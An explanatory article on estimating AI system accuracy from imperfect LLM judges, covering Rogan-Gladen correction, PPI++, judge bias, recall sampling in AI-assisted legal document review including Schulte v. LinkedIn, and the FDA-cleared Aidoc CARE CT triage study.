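Medical screening tests also miss some cases and flag some healthy people. In 1978, Rogan and Gladen showed how to estimate the prevalence of a disease from such a test by solving the equation above for a:

a = (p + t − 1) ÷ (s + t − 1)

For the shop, this gives (0.78 + 0.7 − 1) ÷ (0.9 + 0.7 − 1) = 0.48 ÷ 0.6 = 80%. The denominator, Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that passes correct and incorrect replies equally often. Dividing by J multiplies any error in the numerator by 1/J, which is about 1.7 when J is 0.6 and 5 when J is 0.2.

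The shop has to estimate s and t from a calibration set of replies that both people and the judge have graded. Lee and colleagues give an interval that allows for sampling error in all three inputs:

variance = [ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − a)² × t(1 − t)/m₀ + a² × s(1 − s)/m₁ ] ÷ (s + t − 1)²

Here n is the number of replies that only the judge graded, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of incorrect and correct replies in the calibration set. Suppose the shop has 100 of each. The three terms in the brackets are 0.0000017, 0.000084 and 0.000576, which add up to 0.00066. Dividing by 0.36 gives 0.0018, and 1.96 times the square root of that is 8.4 percentage points. Lee and colleagues recommend also adding one imaginary right verdict and one wrong one to each calibration group, which makes the interval more reliable for small samples. With this adjustment, the interval runs from about 72% to 90%.

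If the shop had instead ignored the judge and had people grade 200 replies chosen at random, its margin would have been 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2/200), or 5.5 points. The judge's 100,000 verdicts therefore made the estimate worse. The judge does even worse by comparison if the shop has to find 100 incorrect replies by grading replies at random. Only one reply in five is incorrect, so people would have to grade about 500, and those labels alone would give a margin of 3.5 points.

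If the shop already has incorrect replies from an earlier test, or writes some on purpose, it can choose how many correct and incorrect replies to use. Lee and colleagues derive a rule that assigns more replies to the group that contributes more to the uncertainty. For this judge, the rule gives 134 correct and 66 incorrect replies, which reduces the margin from 8.4 to 7.7 points.

With a better judge, the correction can be more precise than human labels alone. Lee and colleagues worked out when this happens, assuming that the calibration replies are a large random sample and that the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal. The correction is never more precise if both are below about 85%, and at 90% it is more precise only if the system's true accuracy is between 17% and 83%. They then measured seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers,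 and none was accurate enough. Claude Opus 4.6 was among the closest, so newer models may do better, but no judge can match users' votes perfectly because they are partly a matter of taste. On AlpacaEval, another test that compares answers, the much cheaper GPT-4.1-mini was already accurate enough.

A correction can also make results less accurate if it adds more noise than the bias it removes. Lee and colleagues ranked six chatbots by how often users preferred their answers, using 10% of the human votes for calibration and repeating this 100 times. With Gemini 3 Flash as judge, the raw verdicts never gave the right order, while the corrected ones did 37% of the time. With GPT-4.1, the raw verdicts gave the right order 86% of the time and the corrected ones only 46%. When 40% of the votes were used for calibration, GPT-4.1's corrected verdicts gave the right order more often than the raw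 ones, 75% of the time compared with 61%.

The same method works for grades on a scale, but it needs an error rate for every combination of true and reported grade. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge that reviewed 1,000 papers on a six-point scale and gave too many middling grades. It marked 312 papers as "weak accept" when the true number was 250. Correcting for the judge's errors with 200 labels reduced the estimate to 265.

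### Adjusting a human average with the judge

When the shop applies the Rogan-Gladen correction to a random sample, it wastes information. It uses the human labels only to find out how often the judge errs, and ignores the fact that people found about 80% of the sampled replies correct. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, starts from that human average and uses the judge to adjust it:

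estimate = human average + λ × (judge's pass rate on unlabelled replies − judge's pass rate on labelled replies)

Suppose people grade 200 random replies and find 78% correct. The judge passes 75% of those replies and 78% of the unlabelled ones. The sample was probably a little harder than average, so the estimate should be above 78%. In the original method λ is 1, and the estimate is 78% + 3% = 81%.

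A later version, PPI++, chooses the λ that gives the smallest variance. For this judge, λ is about 0.56, the difference between the share of correct replies among those the judge passes (92%) and among those it rejects (36%). Each extra percentage point in the pass rate is therefore evidence of 0.56 points of extra accuracy, and the estimate becomes 78% + 0.56 × 3% = 79.7%.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared these methods in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* and proved that prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than the Rogan-Gladen correction in large samples. Their formulas give the following margins for the shop's judge, with 200 human labels and 100,000 replies graded only by the judge.

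| Method | 95% margin |
|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen, 100 correct and 100 incorrect replies | 8.4 points |
| Rogan-Gladen, 200 random replies | 7.8 points |
| Human labels alone, 200 random replies | 5.5 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, λ = 1 | 5.2 points |
| PPI++, λ = 0.56 | 4.5 points |

With PPI++, the 200 labels give an estimate about as precise as 300 labels would without a judge. If the judge is useless, the best λ is 0 and the estimate is the average of the human labels, so in large samples PPI++ cannot do worse than human labels alone. With λ fixed at 1, a poor judge can make the estimate less precise.

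### When the labels come from an earlier version

PPI++ is the better choice if the labelled replies are a random sample of the replies the shop wants to assess. But companies often reuse old labels, and the other method can then be better.

Suppose the 200 labels come from last year's version of the system, which was right 80% of the time. An update has since lowered accuracy to 50%, but only the judge has graded the new replies, and it passes 60% of them. If the judge still passes 90% of correct replies and 30% of incorrect ones, the Rogan-Gladen correction gives (0.6 + 0.7 − 1) ÷ 0.6 = 50%, which matches the true accuracy. Prediction-powered inference with λ at 1 gives 80% + (60% − 78%) = 62%. PPI++ gives 80% + 0.56 × (60% − 78%) = 70%, because it gives more weight to the old human average.

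Each method assumes that something different has stayed the same since the old data were labelled. The Rogan-Gladen correction assumes that the judge's error rates on correct and on incorrect replies have not changed, which is the "label shift" assumption from the tests of calibration without labels. Prediction-powered inference with λ at 1 assumes that the average difference between human and judge verdicts has not changed. Lee and colleagues ran a simulation that kept this judge's error rates fixed, set the accuracy of the new outputs at 50% and varied the accuracy of the labelled outputs from 25% to 75%. Only the Rogan-Gladen correction remained unbiased across that range.

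### The most a judge can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, worked out how many labels any such method can save. They assumed that people label a random sample and that the estimate has to be unbiased. With unlimited judge verdicts, the best method reduces the number of labels needed by a share equal to ρ², the squared correlation between human and judge verdicts:

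ρ² = a(1 − a) × (s + t − 1)² ÷ ( p(1 − p) )

For the shop's judge, this is 0.16 × 0.36 ÷ 0.1716, or 34%. PPI++ achieves it, so no other unbiased formula based on the same verdicts would do better. The table gives the saving for three judges and three levels of system accuracy.

| Judge's sensitivity and specificity | System right 50% of the time | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 70% | 38% | 34% | 15% |
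| 90% and 90% | 64% | 53% | 25% |
| 98% and 98% | 92% | 88% | 69% |

The same judge saves fewer labels as the system improves, because mistakes become rare and a larger share of the judge's rejections are false alarms. Dorner and colleagues proved that a judge can save at most half the labels if its accuracy in grading the system's outputs is at least 50% but no higher than the system's own accuracy.

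This follows from the variance of the human labels. In a group of replies of which a share r is correct, the variance of a single label is r(1 − r), which is at least half the smaller of r and 1 − r. If the replies are split into those the judge passed and those it rejected, the average variance within the two groups is therefore at least half the lowest error rate achievable by guessing from the judge's verdicts alone. When the judge is no better than the system, no such guess beats calling every reply correct, which is wrong for a share 1 − a of them. The remaining variance is then at least (1 − a)/2. Without the judge, the variance is a(1 − a), which is less than 1 − a, so the judge removes at most half of it. Because the number of labels needed is proportional to the variance, the judge can at most halve that number.

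This limit matters most for the newest systems, since there may be no stronger model to judge them. In practice the savings were often smaller. On the MMLU exam questions, Dorner and colleagues found savings above half only when leading models of 2024 judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. On MT-Bench, where experts compared chatbots' answers, GPT-4 as judge saved nearly half the labels for some systems, but never a full half. The models are old, but the proof does not depend on which models are used.

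A judge can save more labels when grading is easier than the task itself, as when the judge can test a program by running it. A more accurate judge can also save more, and one that makes half as many mistakes as the system could save up to three quarters of the labels. Companies that use a much larger model to judge small, cheap ones may therefore save many labels.

A judge's rate of agreement with people is a poor guide to its value. Suppose a system is right 90% of the time and a judge passes 90% of its outputs at random. The judge agrees with people on 82% of outputs, but its verdicts give no information about which ones are wrong, so using it doesn't reduce the number of human labels needed.

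A judge that agrees with people most of the time can still rank systems in the wrong order. Suppose the judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. System A gets the same 80 right plus 5 more, and system B gets those 85 right plus another 5. If the judge grades both systems against its own answers, then on the 20 questions it got wrong, it rejects correct answers and accepts wrong ones. System A scores 95% and system B 90%, though their true accuracies are 85% and 90%.

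### Correcting a known bias without labels

Judges often favour longer or more elaborate answers, and some researchers try to correct for this with a statistical model instead of human labels. The model assumes that the judge's choice between two answers depends on the difference in their quality plus a bonus for length. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) showed that comparisons alone cannot separate quality from the length bonus. The model predicts the same verdicts if every long answer is one point better and the bonus is one point smaller. 48 sets of real verdicts gave no information about the size of the bonus, and using 26 times as many comparisons made no difference.

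Software that fits such a model still produces an estimate because it assumes that quality and length are unrelated. The correction improved results on a benchmark with bad answers made to look attractive, but worsened them on two others, where length and quality were more closely correlated.

Xu and colleagues propose two remedies. The first is to use a few answers with trusted labels to check whether the correction brings the ranking closer to the truth. With at least ten such answers, no harmful correction passed this check in 6,000 trials, though the true rate at which harmful corrections pass could be as high as 6%. The second is to show the judge a short and a long version of the same content, so that any difference between the verdicts must come from length.

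The size of the bias depends on the judge. GPT-4o-mini preferred the more elaborate of two equally good answers every time. Of fifteen judges, the correction clearly helped five cheaper models on a test designed so that length and quality were unrelated, and made no difference for the leading models.

### Error rates measured on another system

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, May 2026), from the job-search company Indeed, shows that the Rogan-Gladen correction can go badly wrong when a company measures a judge's sensitivity and specificity once and reuses them for every new system. Reusing them would save a company that tests many systems a lot of labelling, and it would work if sensitivity and specificity depended only on the judge.

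Fiedler tested two small open models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. A judge read each model's reasoning, with the final answer removed, and decided whether it led to the correct answer. A random third of the questions served as the calibration set. The table gives the results for biology with Mistral Large as judge. The last row applies the error rates measured on Qwen to both models, as a company might if it had labels for an existing system but none for a new one.

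| | Gemma 3 | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 76.6% | 71.8% |
| Judge's sensitivity | 74.6% | 98.8% |
| Judge's specificity | 34.8% | 39.5% |
| Judge's pass rate | 69.9% | 82.6% |
| Corrected with Qwen's error rates | 24.4% | 57.7% |

The judge rejected a quarter of Gemma's correct answers and almost none of Qwen's, so Gemma had the lower pass rate even though it was the better model. Correcting both pass rates with the same judge error rates made the error larger, because this divides the difference in pass rates by J. The corrected difference was −12.7 ÷ 0.38, or about −33 points. Gemma's true lead over Qwen was 4.8 points. The next table compares the estimates of that lead, with their 95% intervals.

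| Method | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Raw pass rates | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
| Rogan-Gladen, labels for Qwen only | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Rogan-Gladen, labels for each model | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) |
| PPI++, labels for each model | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | +13.7 (+4.2 to +22.4) |

A company that trusted the second row would have been confident that the worse model was much better. The intervals account for chance in the choice of questions, but not for the judge treating the two models differently. Using separate labels for each model removed the false certainty but made the intervals too wide to be useful. With about as many labels as the second row, PPI++ correctly identified the better model but overstated its lead. With Mistral Large, the PPI++ interval did not contain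 the true value, possibly because the labelled questions happened to favour Gemma.

Fiedler's test may make judges look worse than they usually are, because it would count a judge as mistaken for rejecting poor reasoning that reached the right answer. But this would not justify using the same correction for different systems, since a company's own judge could also be stricter with one system's style than with another's.

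Fiedler recommends reporting J for each system and the difference between the two values, all with intervals. In biology, these figures gave a clear warning. With Mistral Large, J was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen, and the interval for the difference excluded zero. In mathematics, the interval included zero, so there was no such warning. Yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind Qwen, with an interval of 3.0 to 15.6, when the two models were practically equal.

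Checking whether the judge treats two systems alike requires labels for both, which removes much of the reduction in labelling. A company with those labels can use PPI++ for each system and no longer needs the shared error rates. On law questions, Mistral Large passed 72.3% of Gemma's answers, although only 33.4% were correct. With labels for 367 questions, PPI++ estimated that 37.0% were correct, with an interval of 32.2% to 42.1%.

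### Examples in the judge's prompt

A judge's error rates can also change when the system stays the same and only the judge's instructions change. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi, November 2026) tested this with Llama 3.1 8B. The judge read four worked examples, each ending in "Yes" (accept) or "No" (reject), then checked answers to questions about video clips against reference answers. For each of two datasets, two people graded 200 answers, and another language model settled their disagreements. The researchers changed the examples but kept the answers the same.

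| Examples marked "Yes" | NExT-QA, accepted | MSVD-QA, accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | 58.0% | 64.0% |
| 2 of 4, first set | 55.5% | 61.5% |
| 2 of 4, second set | 55.0% | 66.0% |
| 3 of 4 | 86.0% | 83.0% |
| Human graders | 56.5% | 63.5% |

Three "Yes" examples raised the judge's acceptance rate far above that of the human graders, but three "No" examples did not lower it. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the judge already leans towards "Yes", which "No" examples first have to overcome. They did not record the token probabilities needed to test this. The evidence also comes from one small judge and a single set with mostly "Yes" examples, and that set had a different mix of question types from the others. In a separate test with one example, accuracy as scored by the judge was 5 to 7 points higher when the example was a "Yes", which supports the direction of the effect but not its size.

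On NExT-QA, the judge's sensitivity was 73% and its specificity 62% when the prompt had one "Yes" example, and 94% and 24% when it had three. If a company measured the judge's error rates with the first prompt and then switched to the second, the Rogan-Gladen formula would give an accuracy of 135%. An accuracy above 100% is obviously wrong, but a smaller change to the prompt could produce a wrong figure that looks reasonable. The company therefore has to run the judge again on the labelled answers after every change to its prompt, though people do not have to grade them again.

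Ahmad and colleagues advise using equal numbers of "Yes" and "No" examples. In their tests, this kept the judge's acceptance rate within 2.5 points of the human rate, but the individual verdicts were still poor. With the first balanced set, the judge wrongly accepted 40 of the 200 NExT-QA answers and wrongly rejected 42. Although 41% of its verdicts were wrong, its acceptance rate was only one point off because the two kinds of error nearly cancelled out.

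## Document review in lawsuits: a general model checked by random samples

In a US lawsuit, each side can demand documents relevant to the dispute from the other. A large company may have to search millions of emails, reports and spreadsheets to find them. Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, in *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review* (2026), cite a 2012 survey in which review, the work of reading the documents, made up about 73% of the cost of producing electronic documents.

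General-purpose language models now do some of this reading, following written criteria. Lawyers read a random sample of the results to estimate how accurate they are. The lawyers' labels come from the same documents the models reviewed, which avoids the problem that arose when companies reused a judge's error rates on a new system.

### From training examples to written criteria

Lawyers used to rely on keyword searches to find relevant documents. In a 1985 experiment by Blair and Maron, experienced lawyers believed their searches had found at least 75% of the relevant documents, but the true figure was about 20%.

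In the 2010s, many firms moved to technology-assisted review, or TAR, which uses a classifier trained on lawyers' decisions. In its first form, lawyers mark a set of documents as relevant or irrelevant, and the classifier learns from these labels and scores the whole collection. A second labelled set tests it. Lawyers then read only the documents that score above a cutoff. In a later form, continuous active learning, the classifier retrains as the lawyers work and keeps moving the documents most likely to be relevant to the front of the queue. The lawyers stop when few relevant documents turn up.

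Judge Andrew Peck's 2012 ruling in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe* was the first US court decision to approve technology-assisted review (TAR). He relied partly on studies comparing TAR with manual review, and he expected the lawyers to verify the software's results before they stopped reviewing documents.

A language model can do the same job without the training set. Senior lawyers already write a protocol that tells human reviewers what counts as relevant, and the model can work from much the same text. *Beyond the Bar* tested this with GPT-4 in a live case in 2024. According to Ahmadia and colleagues, the model found 96% of the relevant documents, while the human reviewers found about 55%.

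Lawyers still need two smaller sets of labelled documents. They use one set, often a few dozen documents at a time, to improve the instructions. The other is a random validation sample that played no part in writing the instructions. Ahmadia and colleagues, three of whom work for Relativity, which sells review software, recommend testing on about 1,000 documents before the full run and on another random sample at the end. They advise testing again if the instructions, the model or the documents change.

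### Recall, precision and elusion

Recall (sensitivity) is the share of relevant documents that the review finds, and precision (positive predictive value) is the share of selected documents that are relevant. Elusion is the share of set-aside documents that are relevant.

A low elusion rate is easy to mistake for high recall. Ahmadia and colleagues give the example of a million documents, 100,000 of them relevant. The review selects 100,000 documents, but only 55,000 of these are relevant. The other 45,000 relevant documents are among the 900,000 set aside, so elusion is only 5% although the review has missed almost half of what it was looking for. The two measures are related by

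recall = relevant documents found ÷ (relevant documents found + elusion × documents set aside)

Suppose a company produces 16,000 relevant documents and sets aside a million others. Its lawyers read a random 1,500 of the million and find 6 relevant ones. Elusion is 6/1,500, or 0.4%, which suggests that the company missed 4,000 relevant documents. Estimated recall is 16,000 ÷ 20,000, or 80%.

That estimate depends on only six documents. The 95% interval for elusion runs from 0.15% to 0.87%, or about 1,500 to 8,700 missed documents, so recall could be anywhere from 65% to 92%.

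With a smaller sample, the company might find no relevant documents. Webber (2012) warned in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* that this can give a misleading impression of perfect recall. If elusion is 0.4%, a random sample of 300 has a 30% chance of containing no relevant documents. By the rule of three, a sample with none is still compatible with an elusion rate of 1%, which would mean 10,000 missed documents and a recall of 62%.

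### Why rare documents make recall expensive

Lawyers often describe a sample by its margin of error, and 385 documents is a common choice because it gives a margin of 5 points. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) criticises this habit for implying that the sample also measures recall to within 5 points. A random sample of 385 documents can estimate with that precision what share of the collection is relevant. But only relevant documents count towards recall, and in the example the sample would include about eight. If the review had found six of the eight, the interval for recall would run from 41% to 93%.

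*Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) explains that the sample size needed is inversely proportional to the prevalence of relevant documents. By Anglin's figures, estimating a recall of 80% to within 5 percentage points requires 245 relevant documents. The table shows how many randomly chosen documents lawyers would have to read to find that many.

| Share of documents that are relevant | Random documents needed |
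|---|---|
| 25% | 980 |
| 10% | 2,450 |
| 2% | 12,250 |
| 0.5% | 49,000 |

In one case that Ahmadia and colleagues cite, handling 322,524 documents cost $791,700, or about $2.45 each. At that price, a sample of 12,250 documents would cost about $30,000, which may be reasonable in a large antitrust case but not in a dispute over one employee's dismissal.

Lawyers who use a trained classifier can save some of this work by mixing random documents into the review itself. Their decisions on these documents train the classifier, complete part of the review and help to estimate recall, but the classifier finds relevant documents more slowly. A language model that works from instructions doesn't learn from these decisions, so they serve only the other two purposes.

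### Sampling each group separately

Stratified sampling divides the documents into groups and takes a random sample from each. It helps most when the missed documents are concentrated in a small group that lawyers can identify in advance, such as the documents the model scored as borderline.

Suppose that 100,000 of the million documents set aside are borderline, and that 3,600 of these are relevant. The other 900,000 contain only 400 relevant documents. The lawyers read 750 from each group and estimate the number missed by multiplying each group's size by the share of relevant documents in its sample. The margin of error is

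margin = 1.96 × √( Σ N² × p(1 − p)/n )

where N is a group's size, p its share of relevant documents and n its sample size. This gives a margin of about 1,900 missed documents, compared with 3,200 for a simple random sample of 1,500. To get the same margin without groups, the lawyers would have to read about 4,200 documents.

However, the formula is too optimistic when a sample contains few relevant documents. The 750 documents sampled from the larger group would include no relevant ones 72% of the time. In that case, by the rule of three, the group could still hold 3,600 relevant documents, so the lawyers would know much less about it than about the borderline documents.

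Separate samples can also expose mistakes by human reviewers. In continuous active learning, reviewers read many documents and mark them irrelevant, while the software leaves others unread. A common check samples only the unread documents, so it can miss reviewers' mistakes. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, by Douglas Forrest, who advises plaintiffs, gives a hypothetical example.

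| | Marked relevant | Marked irrelevant | Never read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 250,000 | 750,000 | 4,000,000 |
| Sample | 500 | 500 | 2,000 |
| Relevant in sample | 450 | 200 | 40 |
| Estimated relevant | 225,000 | 300,000 | 80,000 |

If the lawyers sample only the unread documents and trust every human decision, estimated recall is 250,000 ÷ 330,000, or 76%. If they sample all three groups, the estimate is 225,000 ÷ 605,000, or 37%.

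Forrest chose extreme numbers, but real reviews have shown similar gaps. ACEDS cites a 2024 comparison by O'Halloran, McManus and colleagues in which checking only the unread documents overstated recall by 16 to 36 percentage points in five instances. The worst estimate was 91% instead of 55%. Judges in two large cases, one over assaults on Uber passengers and one over insulin prices, have rejected proposals to sample only the unread documents. The judge in the insulin case was concerned about "opaque and potentially unreliable recall calculations".

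A simple random sample of the whole collection also reveals human mistakes, and Ahmadia and colleagues recommend it for most cases. In the example with 16,000 documents produced, a sample of 1,500 documents from the whole collection would include about 30 relevant ones. If the review had found 24 of them, the interval for recall would be 63% to 90%. This is about as wide as the interval from the elusion sample, but calculating it doesn't require assuming that all 16,000 are relevant.

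### Two tests of the same product

The law firm Redgrave has published two tests of Relativity's aiR for Review, a product that uses a language model to decide which documents are relevant. The first, *Prompting Change with GenAI in Large-Scale Document Review* by Keeling, Mangum and colleagues, used documents from a closed matter in which a company had answered a regulator's subpoena. Lawyers had already coded the documents. The main sample was 1,600 emails, attachments and other files from employees, stratified by employee and document type.

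The instructions came from the protocol that the human reviewers had used. Keeling and colleagues revised them after trying them on sets of 50 documents. In the first set, aiR classified six documents differently from the lawyers, and two managers from the original review agreed with aiR's classification of five. Some of aiR's apparent mistakes on the 1,600 documents may therefore have been the lawyers' mistakes.

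An early excerpt from the study gave a recall of 89% and a precision of 85%. The final version, in the Journal of Technology Law & Policy's *13th Annual UF Law E-Discovery Conference* (2026), gives 83.9% and 84.7%. Results varied by document type and were more mixed when aiR had to identify the specific issues a document concerned. The model behind aiR was the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, which is much older than the current leading models.

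The recall figure leaves out about 6% of the documents, which aiR could not process. Keeling and colleagues excluded them because they had no text (images, for example), too little text or too much. If these documents were relevant as often as the rest and nobody read them, recall would be about 79%.

In the second test, published in June 2026, Redgrave compared aiR with a team of 24 reviewers using active learning on the same 45,004 documents from a public archive on the opioid maker Mallinckrodt. A document counted as relevant only if it contained evidence that federal rules were followed, violated or recklessly disregarded, so mentioning opioids was not enough. An expert then read a random sample of 1,000 documents without seeing either set of results and marked 73 as relevant. Keeling gives these figures in *Results Are In*, an article on Relativity's blog.

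| | aiR | Active learning team |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 88% | 64% |
| Precision | 29% | 39% |
| Elusion | 1% | 3% |
| Human time | 18 hours | 1,123 hours |

With 73 relevant documents, the 95% interval for recall is about 78% to 93% for aiR and 53% to 74% for the team. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain aiR's lead, although a better team might have narrowed it.

Precision fell from 84.7% in the first test to 29% in the second, partly because relevant documents were rare in the second. The first test's sample was chosen to include a mix of relevant and irrelevant documents. In the second test, aiR selected 88% of the relevant documents and about 17% of the irrelevant ones. At those rates, precision would have been 84% if half the documents had been relevant.

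Faster review also makes validation a larger share of the work. A lawyer who reads one document a minute needs almost 17 hours for a sample of 1,000, about as long as the whole aiR review took.

### What a court would not order

On June 30, 2026, Judge Laurel Beeler signed the first federal court ruling to accept a language model's final decisions on relevance, in *Schulte v. LinkedIn*. Subscribers to LinkedIn Premium accuse the company of monopolising a market. LinkedIn planned to narrow its files with 25 search strings and then have aiR, a language model tool, decide which of the remaining documents were relevant. According to *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles* (Toal, Chepiga and Gotler, 2026), LinkedIn disclosed that it had used no training set and that people were checking samples from each of aiR's categories.

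Andrew Peck, the judge in the 2012 case, points out in *Court greenlights generative AI for document review* (2026) that the subscribers did not object to aiR itself. They wanted LinkedIn to run aiR on all the files without searching first, and to disclose its elusion estimates, its error rate and the number of people checking the results. Beeler refused both requests. She treated aiR as a form of TAR and applied the usual standards of reasonableness and proportionality.

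Beeler gave two reasons for refusing to order disclosure of the figures. An earlier order in the case required each side to disclose only that it intended to use TAR, and LinkedIn had done so. The subscribers also had not identified a specific deficiency in LinkedIn's documents. They pointed to the number of documents for aiR to review, 204,444, which Beeler held was not enough.

The court's last point is statistically sound. The size of a collection is no evidence of a high error rate, and it hardly affects how many documents a sample needs. But there is no statistical reason to assume that a review worked just because no one has found a fault. The subscribers can estimate precision from the documents they receive, but not recall, because the missed documents are in LinkedIn's files.

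They would have to look for indirect signs of a deficiency. ACEDS suggests checking for reports mentioned in the produced emails but missing from the production, unexplained gaps in dates, and documents that appear in another company's files. These signs can show that something is missing, but they give no estimate of how much.

LinkedIn's samples from aiR's categories also cannot measure what the search strings missed. If the strings find 50% of the relevant documents and the review finds 70% of those, overall recall is 35%. Beeler noted that the subscribers had not shown the strings to be too narrow, and told the two sides to discuss the strings within 21 days. Running aiR on everything would have required processing several terabytes of files from 19 people.

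US law requires a reasonable search in proportion to the needs of the case, but it sets no minimum recall. A recall of 70% might therefore be acceptable in a small dispute and inadequate in a large one. The procedure set early in the case strongly affects what the other side can learn about the recall. In the insulin case, both sides had accepted that the company must validate its review, so the judge only had to decide how. ACEDS's *You Can't Compel What You Didn't Negotiate* (2026) describes another case, *James v. Cerebras Systems*, in which the two sides agreed on rules specifically for generative AI.

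A company has good reason to calculate even the figures it does not have to disclose. If the other side later finds that an important document is missing, the company may have to defend its review in court, and Peck still considers recall, precision and elusion important for that purpose.

### Does a good recall figure settle the matter?

Neil Cameron, an analyst at Legal IT Insider, argues that lawyers rely too heavily on these figures. At a conference in early 2026, Peck played the judge in a mock hearing and approved a review by aiR based on its validation statistics. In *Legalweek's GenAI mock courtroom may be the warning nobody heeded*, Cameron objected that recall and precision measure retrieval but not interpretation. Lawyers also use such products to summarise documents, group them by theme and explain why some are privileged, meaning the other side has no right to see them. Cameron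 added that the same instructions can give different results an hour later, and that language models had not been through the independent tests that TAR had.

The objection about interpretation is weak when the model is deciding whether a document is relevant, because a random sample tests the decisions themselves, whatever process led to them. Variation between runs is also manageable, because the sample measures the decisions from the run the company used. If the company runs the model again and many decisions change, it needs to check them again. Cameron largely accepts this in *Gen AI TAR*, a later article on Redgrave's second test, and writes that people should stop claiming AI can't apply a complex protocol to a yes-or-no question.

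The objection is much stronger for summaries. A model can select the right email and then leave its most important sentence out of the summary, and the email would still count toward recall. Experts could label a sample of summaries as accurate or misleading, but this would take longer than judging relevance, and they would probably disagree more often. Neither Redgrave test measured summaries. Decisions about privilege fall in between, because lawyers can check a sample of them even if the model's reasons are harder to grade.

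Cameron also complains that the profession is letting AI mark its own homework. The best evidence for this concern comes from active learning, the older method. In Redgrave's second test, the active learning software reported 100% recall after a check of the documents it had set aside, while the expert's sample of the whole collection showed 64%. The reviewers had wrongly rejected relevant documents, and the software's check did not cover those. This is a strong argument for independently sampling the whole collection.

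The expert's labels were imperfect too. After the blind reading, the expert reread 151 documents that aiR had selected but the expert had marked irrelevant, this time seeing aiR's reasons and quotations. The expert changed ten to relevant and six to borderline. If those ten are relevant, the expert had missed at least 10 of 83 relevant documents, or 12%. Keeling presents this as a benefit of the software. Cameron replies that fluent reasons may have persuaded the expert without being right, and that nobody checked whether aiR's reasons could also have led the expert to reverse correct decisions.

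The ten changes would hardly affect aiR's recall, which would be 74 of 83, or 89%. Its precision would rise from 29% to about a third. But label errors can matter a lot when a sample contains only a few relevant documents. In the example with 6 relevant documents among 1,500, estimated recall would rise from 80% to 86% if two of the six were really irrelevant, and fall to 75% if the lawyers had missed two other relevant documents.

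Ahmadia and colleagues recommend labelling the sample blind, then reviewing the disagreements and recording every change. This preserves the original labels, so a court can see how much the review changed the result. Cameron would also have an independent expert judge whether the changes were right.

Recall also counts every relevant document equally, so an email that could decide a case counts no more than a routine invoice. Lawyers can read the missed documents in a sample to see whether any are important. But with only six to read, they have about an even chance of seeing no examples of a kind of document that makes up a tenth of the estimated 4,000 missed.

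## CT scan triage: a foundation model tested finding by finding

In January 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared a system that looks for 11 urgent conditions in CT scans, which are cross-sectional X-ray images of the body. Aidoc, an Israeli company, built the system on a single broadly trained medical model called CARE. Aidoc sells it together with alerts for three conditions that already had clearance, so a hospital gets alerts for 14 "findings", the radiologists' term for abnormalities. Aidoc uses CARE, a general model, for a narrow task here, and it measured the model's errors separately for each new finding.

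### One model, many yes-or-no questions

CARE is a foundation model, which means its developers trained it on broad data so they could adapt it to many tasks. According to the FDA (2026), Aidoc adapted it by training it further on scans labelled for each finding. Unlike a chatbot, it takes no written instructions from hospital staff, and for each finding it produces either a flag with a small preview image or nothing. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) reported in June that the FDA did not appear to have authorised any device based on generative AI, the kind that writes text.

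A general model like CARE still saves development work. When the FDA cleared a rib fracture detector built on the first version of CARE, Aidoc said that foundation models shorten development from years to weeks. But good results on rib fractures cannot be used to estimate the error rate for appendicitis. In March 2026, the FDA cleared four more detectors built on a foundation model, including one for collapsed lungs, and Aidoc had again tested each on 280 labelled scans.

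### The pivotal study

Emergency departments usually read scans in the order they arrive. Aidoc's system checks each scan as it comes in and, if it detects a possible finding, notifies a radiologist after 45 seconds on average. The radiologist can then open that scan early. Every scan stays in the normal queue, and a doctor reads all of them.

Aidoc ran the pivotal study, the main test behind its application, and the FDA published the company's summary of it. For each finding, Aidoc used 280 scans, about half of which showed the finding. Many scans were used for more than one finding, so the study had 1,769 in all. They came from six US sites, and each was taken at a different time or place from the training scans. Three senior radiologists labelled them. The goals were an AUROC above 0.95 and sensitivity and specificity above 80%, and the results for all 11 findings met them.

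| Finding | Scans with / without it | Sensitivity (95% interval) | Specificity (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diverticulitis (inflamed pouches in the bowel) | 146 / 134 | 98.6% (95.1–99.8) | 98.5% (94.7–99.8) |
| Abscess in the abdomen or pelvis | 139 / 141 | 95.0% (89.9–98.0) | 95.7% (91.0–98.4) |
| Appendicitis | 141 / 139 | 97.9% (93.9–99.6) | 97.8% (93.8–99.6) |
| Poor blood supply to the bowel, or gas in its wall | 146 / 134 | 96.6% (92.2–98.9) | 96.3% (91.5–98.8) |
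| Obstructing kidney stone | 150 / 130 | 94.0% (88.9–97.2) | 96.9% (92.3–99.2) |
| Small bowel obstruction | 154 / 126 | 95.5% (90.9–98.2) | 96.0% (91.0–98.7) |
| Large bowel obstruction | 145 / 135 | 97.9% (94.1–99.6) | 99.3% (95.9–100) |
| Spleen injury | 140 / 140 | 99.3% (96.1–100) | 98.6% (94.9–99.8) |
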